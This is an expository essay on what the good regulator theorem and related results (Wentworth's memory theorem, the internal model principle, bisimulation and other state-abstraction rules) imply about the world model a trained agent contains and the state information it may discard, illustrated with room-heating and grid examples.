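# Reading a World Model out of a Trained Agent: What Can Be Recovered and What the Agent May Have Discarded

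## What the good regulator theorem proves

An agent that reliably reaches its goals must in some sense reflect the world it acts in. How much of that world a researcher can recover from a trained agent, and how much the agent may have discarded, depends on three easily confused things: what the agent must contain to succeed, what it does contain, and what a given inspection method can detect.

Arguments about what an agent must contain often begin with the good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, gave a short proof and concluded that the brain must, beyond question, model its environment. They proved something considerably weaker. Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have cited the theorem ever since. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the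 Internal Model Principle*, collects examples, including a paper of advice for new robotics students that cites the theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy means learning a model.

### States, actions and models

A state describes the world at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in it. For a device that controls the air in a room, the state might be the temperature and humidity, and the actions might be heating and cooling. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, it might give the probability that a cold, humid room will be warm after ten minutes of heating. Reward is a numerical score for what happens at each step, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action, based on what it has observed and its current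 goal, if it has one.

The phrase "world model" has two uses. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, uses it for a learned representation of how an environment changes that is good enough to support prediction and simulation. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) includes both, using "state" for the internal account of the current environment and "dynamics" for how that state evolves under actions.

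The difference affects what one can conclude from an experiment. A device whose circuits encode "cold and humid" has a state representation, but it may still be unable to predict what an hour of heating would do. It is clearest to use "world model" only for an approximation of the transition function, and "state representation" for an encoding of the present state.

### The theorem and its proof

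Conant and Ashby's setting involves a single decision. Each state in a set S has a fixed probability. The regulator, the part that acts to keep an outcome steady, responds to the state with an action from a set R. The state and action determine the outcome through a known function, z = ψ(r, s). The conditional distribution p(R|S), the probability of each action in each state, completely describes the regulator. In the terms above, the regulator is a policy with perfect information, because its input is the true state.

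That last feature reflects a preference of Conant and Ashby's, who considered regulation superior when it responds to the cause of a disturbance before any error occurs. A centre in a cow's brain raises heat production only after the blood has cooled, but nerves in the skin can detect icy air and trigger a response before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby wrote mainly about this second kind of regulation, though they held that much of their argument also applies to correcting errors after they occur.

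They considered several tests of success, including whether the outcome always falls in a set of good outcomes and whether its root-mean-square size is small. They settled on entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), which measures how widely the outcomes scatter. It is zero when a single outcome is certain and one bit when two are equally likely. Entropy has the advantage of applying even when outcomes can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish a trawler catches. They define an optimal regulator as one that makes H(Z) as small as possible.

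According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator acts by a mapping h from S to R that assigns exactly one action to each state.

The main part of the proof is a lemma that, in any given state, every action an optimal regulator might take leads to the same outcome. If this were false, then in some state s the regulator would sometimes take r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other in that state alone would raise the total probability of one outcome, lower that of the other by the same amount, and change nothing else. At least one direction of shift makes the two probabilities more unequal, which always lowers entropy. For example, two outcomes at 0.5 each carry one bit, while at 0.6 and 0.4 they carry about 0.97. The altered regulator would therefore have a lower H(Z) than the optimal one,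 which is a contradiction.

The last step is to remove the randomness. By the lemma, an optimal regulator can randomize only between actions that lead to the same outcome in a given state. We can therefore give one of those actions probability one and the rest zero without changing the outcomes or H(Z). Doing this for every state leaves one action per state, so the regulator is a mapping from states to actions. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator, where "simplest" means only that it contains no randomness.

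This is weaker than the claim about "every" good regulator in Conant and Ashby's title, as they acknowledge. Other regulators may do just as well without being mappings, but Conant and Ashby dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. Thobani restates the result more cautiously, saying that if a good regulator exists, then some good regulator is a deterministic function of the state. He adds that a noiseless device may be harder to build than a slightly noisy one, so it is doubtful that the deterministic regulator should be called "simplest".

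### Isomorphism, homomorphism and a bare mapping

Conant and Ashby's proof does not establish the claim in their abstract that a regulator both maximally successful and maximally simple "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated".

A homomorphism is a map that preserves structure and may send several states of the world to one state of the model. For machines that change over time, Conant and Ashby borrow a definition from automata theory. Let δ(s, i) be the state that follows s on input i, and let δ′ be the corresponding function for the model. The map h, together with a map g on the inputs, must satisfy h(δ(s, i)) = δ′(h(s), g(i)), along with a matching condition on outputs. This means that letting the world take a step and then translating the result into the model gives the same state as translating first and then letting the model take a step. An isomorphism is a homomorphism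 that is also one-to-one, so different states of the world remain different in the model.

The mapping in the theorem need not be one-to-one or preserve how states change. The proof treats S as a list of states with probabilities and never uses the transition function, so changing the order in which the states follow one another would not affect it. Conant and Ashby use a looser relation, in which the regulator and the system share an input and the regulator's output is the system's output mapped through h. They still call this a type of isomorphism. They acknowledge that "one could make practically any assertion one likes" and then make it true by adjusting the definitions, but they believe their own case is coherent enough to avoid this objection.

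The abstract's word "isomorphic" still influences how later papers describe the theorem. According to Li and colleagues, Conant and Ashby took it to show that a minimal regulator is an isomorphic model of its world, though Li and colleagues consider its premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. Thobani describes a 2021 paper by Piantadosi that cites the theorem in support of a model whose dynamics mirror those of its target, but nothing in the proof supports that reading.

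### A room with four states

A small example shows how much a good regulator can ignore. A room is cold or hot, and dry or humid, and the four combinations are equally likely, so it takes two bits to specify the state. The regulator can heat or cool. Heating a cold room or cooling a hot one makes it comfortable; cooling a cold room leaves it too cold, and heating a hot one leaves it too hot. A regulator that heats when the room is cold and cools when it is hot, whatever the humidity, makes the room comfortable every time. H(Z) is then zero, the lowest possible value, and any other choice of actions gives a higher one.

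The regulator's mapping sends both cold states to "heat" and both hot states to "cool". Someone who knows the mapping and watches the actions can recover the temperature, which is one of the state's two bits, but learns nothing about the humidity.

Humidity might strongly affect what the room does next. Suppose that a dry room, once heated, is hot by the following morning, while a humid one is cold again. Tomorrow the dry room will need cooling and the humid one heating, but today the mapping classes both as "a room that needs heating". No rule can predict tomorrow's class correctly for both rooms from that class alone. The mapping is therefore not a homomorphism of the room's dynamics, even though the regulator that follows it is optimal.

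If a better appliance made the room comfortable whichever button the regulator pressed, a regulator that always pressed "heat" would be deterministic and optimal, but its actions would carry no information about the room. Thobani makes the same objection with a golf putter. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the club, so a putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator. Its angle is trivially a function of the hole's position, because a constant is a function of anything, but it doesn't model where the hole is in any interesting sense.

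A good regulator doesn't have to discard information. Suppose the ordinary appliance had a second heating button with the same effect as the first. A regulator could press button A when the room is cold and dry, button B when it is cold and humid, and "cool" when it is hot. This regulator is deterministic and as optimal as the original, so it also satisfies the theorem, and its actions reveal the humidity of every cold room.

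| State of the room | One heating button | One action suits every state | Two heating buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, dry | Heat | Heat | Heat A |
| Cold, humid | Heat | Heat | Heat B |
| Hot, dry | Cool | Heat | Cool |
| Hot, humid | Cool | Heat | Cool |
| Information about the state in the action | 1 bit of 2 | 0 bits of 2 | 1.5 bits of 2 |

A second cooling button, chosen in the same way, would make the mapping one-to-one and preserve both bits. The theorem therefore permits information loss but doesn't predict it. Predicting it would require a stricter idea of simplicity, such as a preference for the regulator whose actions vary least. Thobani uses that idea when he fixes the putter at a single angle. Under the 1970 criterion, a putter whose angle changed with the position of the hole, by any fixed rule, would count as equally simple. It is a separate question which distinctions a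 task forces an agent to keep, and answering it requires comparing finer and coarser ways of merging states.

The bits in the table are also bits in the regulator's action. A regulator with one heating button might log every reading from a humidity sensor without ever acting on one, and the theorem does not restrict what such a device stores. Someone who opened the device might therefore find two bits even when success requires only one.

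### Low entropy and good outcomes

Entropy measures how predictable the outcome is, and a predictable outcome can be a bad one. Suppose that Z, the outcome in the four-state room, records only "comfortable" or "uncomfortable". A regulator that cools the room when it is cold and heats it when it is hot then makes it uncomfortable every time. The entropy H(Z) is zero, so the regulator is optimal by Conant and Ashby's definition.

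A reader of *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) illustrated the complaint with streets that tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights this tendency will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, while one that does nothing gets filthy streets every time. Doing nothing therefore produces outcomes with lower entropy, which makes it the better regulator by the theorem's criterion.

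Another reader replied that "good" here means good at keeping the output regular, and that Conant and Ashby stated their measure plainly. A reviewer of Thobani's paper suggested that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that where to put the range was a matter of choice. Both replies are fair to Conant and Ashby's paper, but they don't help anyone who wants to draw conclusions about agents that succeed at something.

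Wentworth's more ambitious answer is to choose Z so that low entropy and high utility coincide. The construction starts with a utility U that has an upper limit and subtracts a constant so that U is always negative. Z is then a string of coin flips whose entropy, given U, is −U bits. Worse results produce longer random strings, so keeping Z predictable means keeping U high. A commenter who worked through the algebra found that the construction needs a correction term, because the overall entropy of Z also includes the uncertainty about U. Wentworth also concedes that the 1970 proof no longer works with this change. Its lemma requires the state and action to determine the outcome, which they don't when the outcome includes coin flips.

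One can also use reward instead of entropy from the start. In a single round where the agent sees the full state, it only needs to pick an action with the highest expected reward for each state. There is therefore always an optimal deterministic policy, and proving this requires no lemma. This removes the garbage, but it also makes it even clearer that the result has little to do with models.

### A policy under another name

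The function h takes a state and returns an action, which is what a policy does. Wentworth points out that the proof gives the regulator the state directly, so a regulator could copy its input to its output and qualify as a "model". He grants that the claim is less empty after a small change, in which the regulator instead receives data X from which it could calculate the state, as one might calculate a room's temperature from the resistance of a wire. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves exactly like one that first calculates the state and then acts on the state alone. It need not calculate the state internally, since a table that pairs each reading of the wire with an action would behave identically.

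Conant and Ashby's defenders can answer that the two men used "model" in an older sense than the engineer's. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, explain that in this older sense the regulator *is* a model, a coarse-grained version of the thing it controls, rather than *having* one. They then prove a theorem about having a model, which applies to all good regulators, including agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. Their agent has internal states, and it counts as a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the two never leave once inside. For each internal state, an observer can list the environment states that may accompany it within that set, and can treat the list as what the agent believes. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change consistently with the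 environment's dynamics as the agent acts and receives sensor readings.

This improves on the 1970 theorem by including change over time. But the dynamics are those of the environment the observer started with, so somebody who did not already know them could not learn them from the agent this way. Virgo and colleagues stress that the theorem also allows trivial models. A doorstop has one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, however much happens around it. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The constant regulator in the room has a trivial model, like the doorstop's.

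Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, loosens the notion of a model in another direction. For him, a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest possible description of the world. He measures regulation by how much more compressible the world's output is with the regulator on than with it off. He shows that as this gain grows, the probability that the regulator and the world share little information falls exponentially. The shared information may be about anything, and Ruffini states explicitly that it need not amount to a copy of the dynamics.

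The internal model principle, which control engineers developed in the 1970s, does require such a copy. Under this principle, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate them. Ruffini notes that the classical version holds for linear systems whose rules do not change with time, and that no complete counterpart exists for nonlinear systems without further assumptions about their structure.

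Thobani examines a more general version, due to Wonham, in which the map from disturbance to controller must be one-to-one. That condition excludes a constant controller wherever the disturbance varies, but he argues that it is still too permissive. The spring in a bicycle's suspension shortens and lengthens with the height of the ground beneath the wheel, and with suitable definitions and suitably smooth terrain it meets every condition of the principle. Yet nobody could use the spring to predict the height of the ground ten metres ahead, because all its information comes from the ground beneath the wheel at that moment.

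According to Thobani, the theorem lacks prediction that the agent itself can use. The 1970 regulator does not need to predict, because it observes the state whenever it acts. Wentworth's repaired theorem instead starts with an agent that must store what it has observed before it learns which task it will face.

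## When an agent must carry a model inside it

A device that estimates the state of a room before acting can behave exactly like one that looks up each action in a table, and the 1970 theorem covers both. Concluding that a device must contain something like an estimate therefore requires an assumption about what happens between the reading and the action.

Wentworth's repaired theorem assumes a limited memory between what the agent observes and the task it later faces. Even a device built entirely from lookup tables must then pass everything it will need from its observations through that memory, so an inspector knows where to look.

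### Storing first, learning the task later

An agent receives data X about the state S of some system. It stores M, which depends only on X, and then loses access to X. It next receives data Y, which are independent of X and select the task. Using only M and Y, the agent chooses an action r and receives a utility U(r, s, y), which depends on the action, the true state and the task. The agent never sees the state, so the most it can infer from X is the posterior distribution P(S|X), the probability of each state given X.

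Suppose a device looks after a house in which dry and humid air are equally likely. In the evening it receives one reading, either from a hygrometer that is right 90 per cent of the time or from one that is right 60 per cent of the time. It also receives the time of the reading, which has no bearing on the humidity. During the night it learns what the house contains and must decide whether to run a dehumidifier. Running it is worth the electricity if the probability of humid air is above 0.25 for a valuable painting, 0.5 for books, or 0.75 for an old carpet.

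| Evening reading | Probability of humid air | Painting | Books | Carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, "humid" | 0.9 | Run | Run | Run |
| Cheap, "humid" | 0.6 | Run | Run | Off |
| Cheap, "dry" | 0.4 | Run | Off | Off |
| Accurate, "dry" | 0.1 | Off | Off | Off |

If the house only ever contains books, the device needs only one bit, to record whether the reading was "humid" or "dry". If it may contain any of the three, each row requires a different plan, so the memory must distinguish all four rows. The device never needs the time of the reading.

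### The proof in both directions

Wentworth calls a set of tasks sufficiently rich if, whenever two inputs lead to different posteriors, the best strategy differs in at least one task. He assumes for simplicity that there is only one best strategy. To allow for ties, one can require that for any two inputs with different posteriors, some task has no action that is best for both. The three tasks together satisfy this condition, but the books task alone does not, because running the dehumidifier is best at both 0.9 and 0.6.

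If every input and every task has nonzero probability, the tasks are sufficiently rich, and an optimal agent's memory M holds as little information as optimal play allows, then two inputs x and x′ produce the same memory exactly when they give the same probability distribution over S. In symbols, M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

First, suppose two inputs x and x′ have different posteriors. By richness, some task has no action that is best after both. If the agent stored the same thing for x and x′, it would choose the same way after both in that task, and would do worse than it could have after at least one of them. An optimal agent must therefore store different things for x and x′.

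Now take two inputs x and x′ with the same posterior. The expected utility of action r in task y is Σ P(s|x) U(r, s, y), summed over the states s, and it depends on x only through the posterior. Every action therefore has the same expected utility after x as after x′, whatever the task. If the agent stored different memory values for x and x′, it could merge them without losing expected utility on either input. Other inputs stored under either value would lose none either, because by the first half of the proof they all share this posterior. But the merged memory would hold less information than the supposed minimum, which is a contradiction.

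The device must retain more distinctions when its tasks are rich, whereas a device that only protects books can merge 0.9 with 0.6. The minimality condition makes the device discard information that its tasks don't require. Without that condition, an optimal device may store the time of the reading, or a complete copy of X, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that it has discarded anything.

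A reader of Wentworth's post proposed applying the theorem to neural networks by treating a network's training data as X, its weights as M and a later test input as Y. Wentworth thought the theorem could apply to most architectures if one matched the parts carefully. But ordinary training doesn't require a network to store as little as possible, so the retention half of the theorem is the safer one to apply.

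The choice of S also affects what the memory represents. If S is the current humidity, M is a state representation. M is a world model only if S includes how the environment behaves, such as an unknown transition function, and the tasks depend on that behavior.

Wentworth describes M as isomorphic to the posterior, but here this means only that memory values and posteriors match one to one. The device need not store the number 0.6. It could instead store a row of the table, "painting: run; books: run; carpet: off", so an inspector looking for probabilities would find a list of standing instructions.

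*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, an online essay, is more dismissive. It treats these results as corollaries of a familiar idea in statistics, the minimal sufficient statistic, which is the smallest summary of some data that preserves everything relevant to a given question. An agent with one fixed utility function needs a summary of only what bears on its utility, not a full forecast of events. On this view, regulator theorems are compatible with the success of model-free reinforcement learning, in which agents learn which actions lead to high reward without learning to predict the next state. A reply beneath the essay, apparently Wentworth's own, fully agrees about the 1970 theorem and "at least somewhat" agrees about his version. The criticism is right about an agent with one fixed goal but is weaker when tasks vary, because a memory that serves every task in a rich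 set has to distinguish all the different posteriors.

### Agents that are only nearly optimal

Wentworth's proof requires perfect play, which no trained agent achieves. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version for agents that fall somewhat short of it. The agent has a history of observations and actions and must bet on whether a given sequence of future actions would lead to a given event. Its memory depends on the history alone, so the bet corresponds to Y. Nayebi measures the agent's shortfall as 1 − V/V*, where V is its probability of winning the bet and V* is the best possible probability.

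Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. An agent whose memory merges the two histories must bet the same way after both, so its average shortfall on the pair is at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). With γ = 0.3, for example, the event might be 80 per cent likely after the first history and 20 per cent likely after the second. An agent that always bets on the event has no shortfall after the first history. After the second, it wins 20 per cent of the time when it could have won 80 per cent, a shortfall of 75 per cent. Its average shortfall is therefore 37.5 per cent, and betting at random gives the same average.

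This turns a measured success rate into a limit on merging. If an agent's average shortfall over the whole evaluation is 1 per cent, it can have merged such histories, on bets that expose the difference, in at most about 2.7 per cent of cases. The limit applies only to distinctions that the evaluation tests. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep a distinction its goals never test.

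Even-odds bets also leave gaps, as the books did. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four hidden states. After a certain history, the best bet on every possible event is the same in both environments, although some of the probabilities differ, so even perfect betting would not reveal which environment the agent was in. Varying the odds solves this. If the agent can choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, the chance at which it switches to the lottery reveals the probability of the event. The painting, the books and the carpet work in the same way, but with only three switching points.

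Nayebi also shows when two agents must remember the same things. Suppose that both have a vanishing shortfall on the same bets, and that each memory keeps only the distinctions needed for confident bets. Suppose also that whenever two histories call for different confident bets, at least one bet has opposite right answers after them. The two memories then differ only in how they label their contents, at least for the histories in the evaluation, so an inspector who had decoded one could translate the other. But the agents' success doesn't guarantee that their memories leave out unneeded distinctions, and the same is true in Wentworth's theorem.

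### Reading the memory without the strategies

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected to the claim that the memory M must store the posterior, because many different systems can share the same optimal M. The optimal M depends on which inputs share a posterior, not on what those posteriors are. The commenter's essay *Natural Abstraction* gives the full argument.

In a second house, a wiring fault swaps the labels on both hygrometers, so "humid" means dry. An accurate reading of "humid" now implies a 10 per cent chance of humid air, compared with 90 per cent in the first house. The readings still fall into the same four groups, so the same memory is optimal, value for value. Somebody with complete access to both memories would see identical contents after identical readings. The devices differ in the rule that turns memory values into actions. After an accurate "humid", the first device runs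 the dehumidifier even for the carpet, while the second leaves it off even for the painting.

The posterior is therefore contained in the memory and the policy together. *Natural Abstraction* points out that the agent need not have learned from its observations what each memory value implies, because a designer or training process may have built this into the policy beforehand. If the agent can act optimally under every utility function, one could recover the posterior from its memory and strategies by offering it bets at every possible price and noting where it switches between accepting and refusing.

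With only a few tasks, an agent's choices can narrow a probability only to a range. The first device's choices after an accurate "humid" show that the probability of humid air is above 0.75, but they don't show whether it is 0.8 or 0.9. A set of tasks can be rich enough to distinguish four posteriors and still be too small to recover their values.

Inspecting only the memory shows how it groups the agent's inputs. Once the memory has merged two inputs, the agent can't act on the difference between them unless later data supply it again. But the grouping doesn't show what each memory value means or how the system moves from one state to another. A researcher who already knows how hygrometer readings relate to humidity can label every value with the right posterior, but that knowledge comes from the researcher. The labels also depend on researchers' own knowledge when they find belief states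 in a trained network by comparing its activations with posteriors they have calculated themselves.

### The internal model principle

In Wentworth's theorem, the agent needs a memory because the data are no longer available when it acts. Similarly, in control theory, a controller needs an internal model because it cannot observe the disturbance it has to cancel. Wonham (2018), who developed the internal model principle with Bruce Francis, divides the principle into two claims. The first is that perfect regulation by error feedback, which means responding to the gap between the actual output and the target, requires an internal model. The second is that perfect regulation that survives small changes in the system's parameters requires both error feedback and an internal model.

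Suppose a house loses heat at a constant but unknown rate. A controller that supplies heat in proportion to the error can't hold the target temperature exactly, because at zero error it would supply no heat. A controller that adds up its past errors can, because its running total stops changing when the error reaches zero, and the controller keeps supplying the same amount of heat. The heat loss and the running total then follow the same rule, which is to stay constant. If the loss rose and fell each day, the controller would also need a component that could oscillate with a 24-hour period.

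For linear systems, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* outlines a short proof using the Laplace transform, which turns differential equations into algebra. The transformed target signal is A/B, and the combined response of the controller and the system it controls is N/D, where all four letters are polynomials. With feedback, the transformed error is the transformed target divided by 1 + N/D, which simplifies to AD / (B(D + N)). If the signal does not die away, a factor of B keeps the error from dying away too, unless the same factor appears in D and cancels it. If the controlled system does not already contain that factor, the controller must, so the controller's equations include the signal's dynamics as a factor.

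Wonham's second claim requires robustness, which excludes a controller that measures the outdoor temperature and calculates the heat loss from a formula. This controller responds to the cause of the disturbance, as Conant and Ashby preferred, so it doesn't need to generate the disturbance's pattern internally. It can hold the target exactly without adding up errors, as long as the formula matches the insulation. If the insulation deteriorates slightly, an error appears and persists.

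Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a more abstract version by Hepburn and Wonham, which isn't restricted to linear systems. They identify four assumptions:

1. The environment produces disturbances, and neither the controller nor the system it controls can affect the environment.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
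3. Once it is there, the controller runs on its own, and its next state no longer depends on what it observes.
4. Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

Under these assumptions there is a homomorphism from the environment to the controller, so the controller's states change in step with the environment's, though several environment states may correspond to one controller state. Baltieri and colleagues note that many controllers violate the third assumption. A controller that must keep a noisy system within a margin of error, for example, has to keep reacting to the noise. They also find the fourth assumption hard to motivate, and they show that even without it the controller models the whole system, including itself.

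Their definition also allows a controller that stays in a single state once it has reached the target, and a model with one state cannot distinguish anything. Baltieri and colleagues also place the model outside the controller, in the map that a designer or theorist draws between the two systems. The linear version is more useful for finding a model inside a controller because it identifies a specific component, such as the running total of errors, but it does so only for perfect regulation in linear systems.

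### Beliefs in the agent or in the interpretation

Virgo and colleagues drop the last two assumptions. The short proof of their theorem shows the source of the beliefs that an observer attributes to a successful regulator.

Let m be the agent's internal state and s the state of the environment. Let K be the set of acceptable pairs (m, s) that a good regulator and its environment never leave. The observer attributes to the agent in state m a belief B(m), which is the set of all s for which (m, s) is in K.

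Suppose that the agent in state m acts, receives a sensor reading and moves to state m′. Since the pair never leaves K, B(m′) must contain every state the environment could have reached from a state in B(m) while producing that reading. The new belief may also include other states, which Virgo and colleagues count as forgetting. Conversely, if the beliefs always update in this way, the pair never leaves K. For deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, successful regulation and consistent beliefs are therefore equivalent.

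The beliefs the theorem attributes to an agent can depend heavily on the observer's choice of K. Suppose a thermostat doesn't respond to humidity, and the humidity in its room never changes or affects the temperature. If K includes both dry and humid rooms, the thermostat's beliefs leave the humidity open. But the observer could equally restrict K to dry rooms. The pair never leaves this smaller set either, so the theorem would then attribute to the thermostat complete certainty that the air is dry. If K included only humid rooms, the theorem would attribute to the same thermostat complete certainty that the air is humid.

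Virgo and colleagues accept that one system allows many interpretations. They regard the model as part of a stance an observer takes, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we treat something as having beliefs and goals when this helps us make sense of its behaviour. They add that the choice of interpretation isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system's dynamics. An observer can always choose the largest possible K, which removes the thermostat's spurious certainty about humidity, but the beliefs would still depend on the observer's account of the environment and of which outcomes are acceptable.

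The number of internal states is a property of the agent itself, and it limits how many different beliefs any choice of K can assign to the agent. The theorem does not show that the agent contains a mechanism for making predictions. If the agent has a single fixed goal, its behaviour also provides little evidence for checking the attributed beliefs.

Wentworth's setting allows a stricter test, because one memory value has to serve many tasks. If the device in the house ran the dehumidifier for the carpet but not for the painting after the same reading, no probability of humid air could justify both choices, and the observer would have to give up the claim that the device was acting optimally on a belief about humidity. A thermostat has only one task, so its choices can never conflict in this way.

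## Which differences between states a task forces an agent to keep

To predict what an agent has lost, we need to know which states its task allows it to treat as the same. The 1970 theorem doesn't determine this, but researchers in planning and reinforcement learning have developed stricter rules for merging states, which differ in what they preserve.

The rules apply to Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a room is cold or warm, its air is dry or humid, and its walls are white or blue, which makes eight states. Each hour, the agent heats the room or leaves the heater off. Heating a cold room makes it warm by the end of the hour with probability 0.8 if the air is dry and 0.4 if it is humid. An unheated cold room stays cold, and a warm room stays warm whatever the agent does. The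 agent loses a point for each hour that starts with the room cold and for each hour in which it heats a warm room. Humidity and wall colour never change.

Temperature changes the best action here, humidity changes only how quickly the room warms, and wall colour changes nothing.

### Identical rewards and dynamics

The strictest rule is bisimulation, which Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted from the study of concurrent processes. Two states s and u are bisimilar if they satisfy two conditions for every action a:

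- R(s, a) = R(u, a), so the action earns the same expected reward in both.
- P(X|s, a) = P(X|u, a) for every class X of merged states, so the action is equally likely to lead into each class from both.

The definition refers to the classes it defines, so one finds them by starting with large groups and splitting them. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that makes only the necessary splits. In the room, the agent loses a point for leaving the heater off when it is cold and none when it is warm, so the cold and warm states separate. Heating takes a cold, dry room into the warm group with probability 0.8 and a cold, humid one with probability 0.4, so the cold group splits by humidity. No other split is needed, so the eight states become three classes: cold and dry, cold and humid, and warm.

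Even the strictest rule discards wall colour, along with the humidity of warm rooms. Repainting the walls every night on a complicated schedule would not change the three classes, because bisimulation preserves only the dynamics between classes. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) has a similar example of a room of dirty dishes, in which the classes depend on where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but not on the wallpaper.

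Givan and his co-authors showed that an optimal policy for the reduced model directly gives an optimal policy for the original. An agent could therefore plan optimally with three states and be unable to represent the colour of the walls.

### Different actions that do the same job

Bisimulation compares actions by name, so it separates some similar states. Ravindran and Barto (2004), in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, describe a grid that is symmetrical about its diagonal. Squares A and B mirror each other and are equally far from the goal, but the agent gets closer by moving east from A and north from B. Moving east has different effects in the two squares, so they aren't bisimilar.

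An MDP homomorphism can merge them because it also relabels actions. It consists of a map f on states and, for each state s, a map gₛ on the actions available there. The reduced model, with transition function P′ and reward R′, must satisfy:

- P′(f(s), gₛ(a), f(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″), summed over every state s″ that f sends to f(s′).
- R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a).

This is the homomorphism Conant and Ashby borrowed from automata theory, but it adds probabilities and rewards, and its translation of an action depends on the state.

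The saving can be large. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, 2008) studies a cross-shaped maze with a reward at the centre and four arms of six squares each. No two of its 25 squares are bisimilar, but relabelling reduces them to seven classes, one for the centre and one for each distance from it.

An agent that used the seven-class model would still need to know which arm it was in, because "towards the centre" means south in one arm and west in another. The translation gₛ depends on the arm, so that information must be somewhere in the agent outside the model. A researcher who found the model and looked no further would wrongly conclude that the agent had discarded this information.

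### Identical values and identical best actions

Looser rules compare states by the reward the agent can get from them. The optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), is the expected future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) set out five rules for merging states in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* and restate them in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. They call the strictest rule "model irrelevance", which many later papers treat as a synonym for bisimulation. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* distinguishes the two and finds that bisimulation can merge more states.

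| Rule | Merged states must have the same | Classes in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | Rewards and probabilities of reaching each class | 3 |
| Values under all policies | Value of each action, under every policy that treats merged states alike | 3 |
| Optimal values | Q*(s, a) for each action | 3 |
| Best action and its value | Best action, and Q* for that action | 3 |
| Best action | Best action | 2 |

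A cold, dry room takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 hours to warm on average, and a cold, humid one takes 2.5, so heating has a Q-value of −1.25 in the first and −2.5 in the second. An agent with accurate values must distinguish the two states. If it only has to choose the right action, it can merge them, because heating is best in both.

Unlike the room, a small maze can have states with equal values but different dynamics. Two parallel corridors run east to a goal, each with two squares before it, and every move gives a reward of −1. In the first square of either corridor, moving east leaves the agent one move from the goal, and any other move hits a wall. Both first squares therefore have Q-values of −2 for east and −3 for everything else. In the second square of the upper corridor, moving south also hits a wall. In the lower corridor, it drops the agent into a pit, and getting back to the square takes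 five more moves, so the Q-value of moving south is −7 instead of −2.

The first squares of the two corridors are equally far from the goal and have identical optimal values, but they lead to squares that are not equivalent. Bisimulation keeps them apart, and relabelling can't make them equivalent, because no action in the upper corridor is as bad as stepping into the pit. The optimal-value rule merges them. An agent that follows this rule acts optimally, but at the first square it can't predict whether there is a pit ahead. The rule based on all policies keeps the squares apart, because a policy that sometimes stepped south would do worse in the lower corridor.

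A feature can also matter only to actions that the agent never takes. Walsh, Li and Littman built a grid with a colour setting that affects only the penalty for changing the colour, and changing it is never worthwhile. A state representation must keep the colour and both coordinates to preserve every optimal Q-value, but only the coordinates to preserve the best action and its value, and only one coordinate to preserve the best action alone.

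The loosest rule is enough for acting but not for planning or learning. Suppose going left at a fork leads to a square where moving east earns ten points, and going right leads to a square where moving east earns one. East is the best move in both squares, so the rule merges them. An agent can still follow the optimal policy (left, then east), but if it plans with the merged square, it has no reason to prefer left. Walsh and colleagues report that planning with merged states gives an optimal policy under the first four rules but can fail to under the fifth. Q-learning, which learns Q-values by trial and error, is guaranteed to converge only under the first three.

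How an agent learned therefore affects what we should expect to find in it. An agent that learned by estimating values had a use for the room's humidity during training, even if its final policy doesn't need it, while an agent that learned by copying an expert's actions never had a use for it.

### Nearly equal states

Exact equality is rare outside constructed examples, and a trained agent may merge states that are only similar. Ravindran and Barto consider a version of their grid in which moving east succeeds with probability 0.9 and moving north with probability 0.8. One can still merge the mirrored squares and give the merged square the average, 0.85. They prove that the resulting policy loses at most

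2/(1 − γ) × (Kᵣ + γ/(1 − γ) × δᵣ × Kₚ/2),

where γ is the discount factor, by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay, Kᵣ and Kₚ are the largest errors in reward and in transition probabilities, and δᵣ is the range of rewards in the reduced model.

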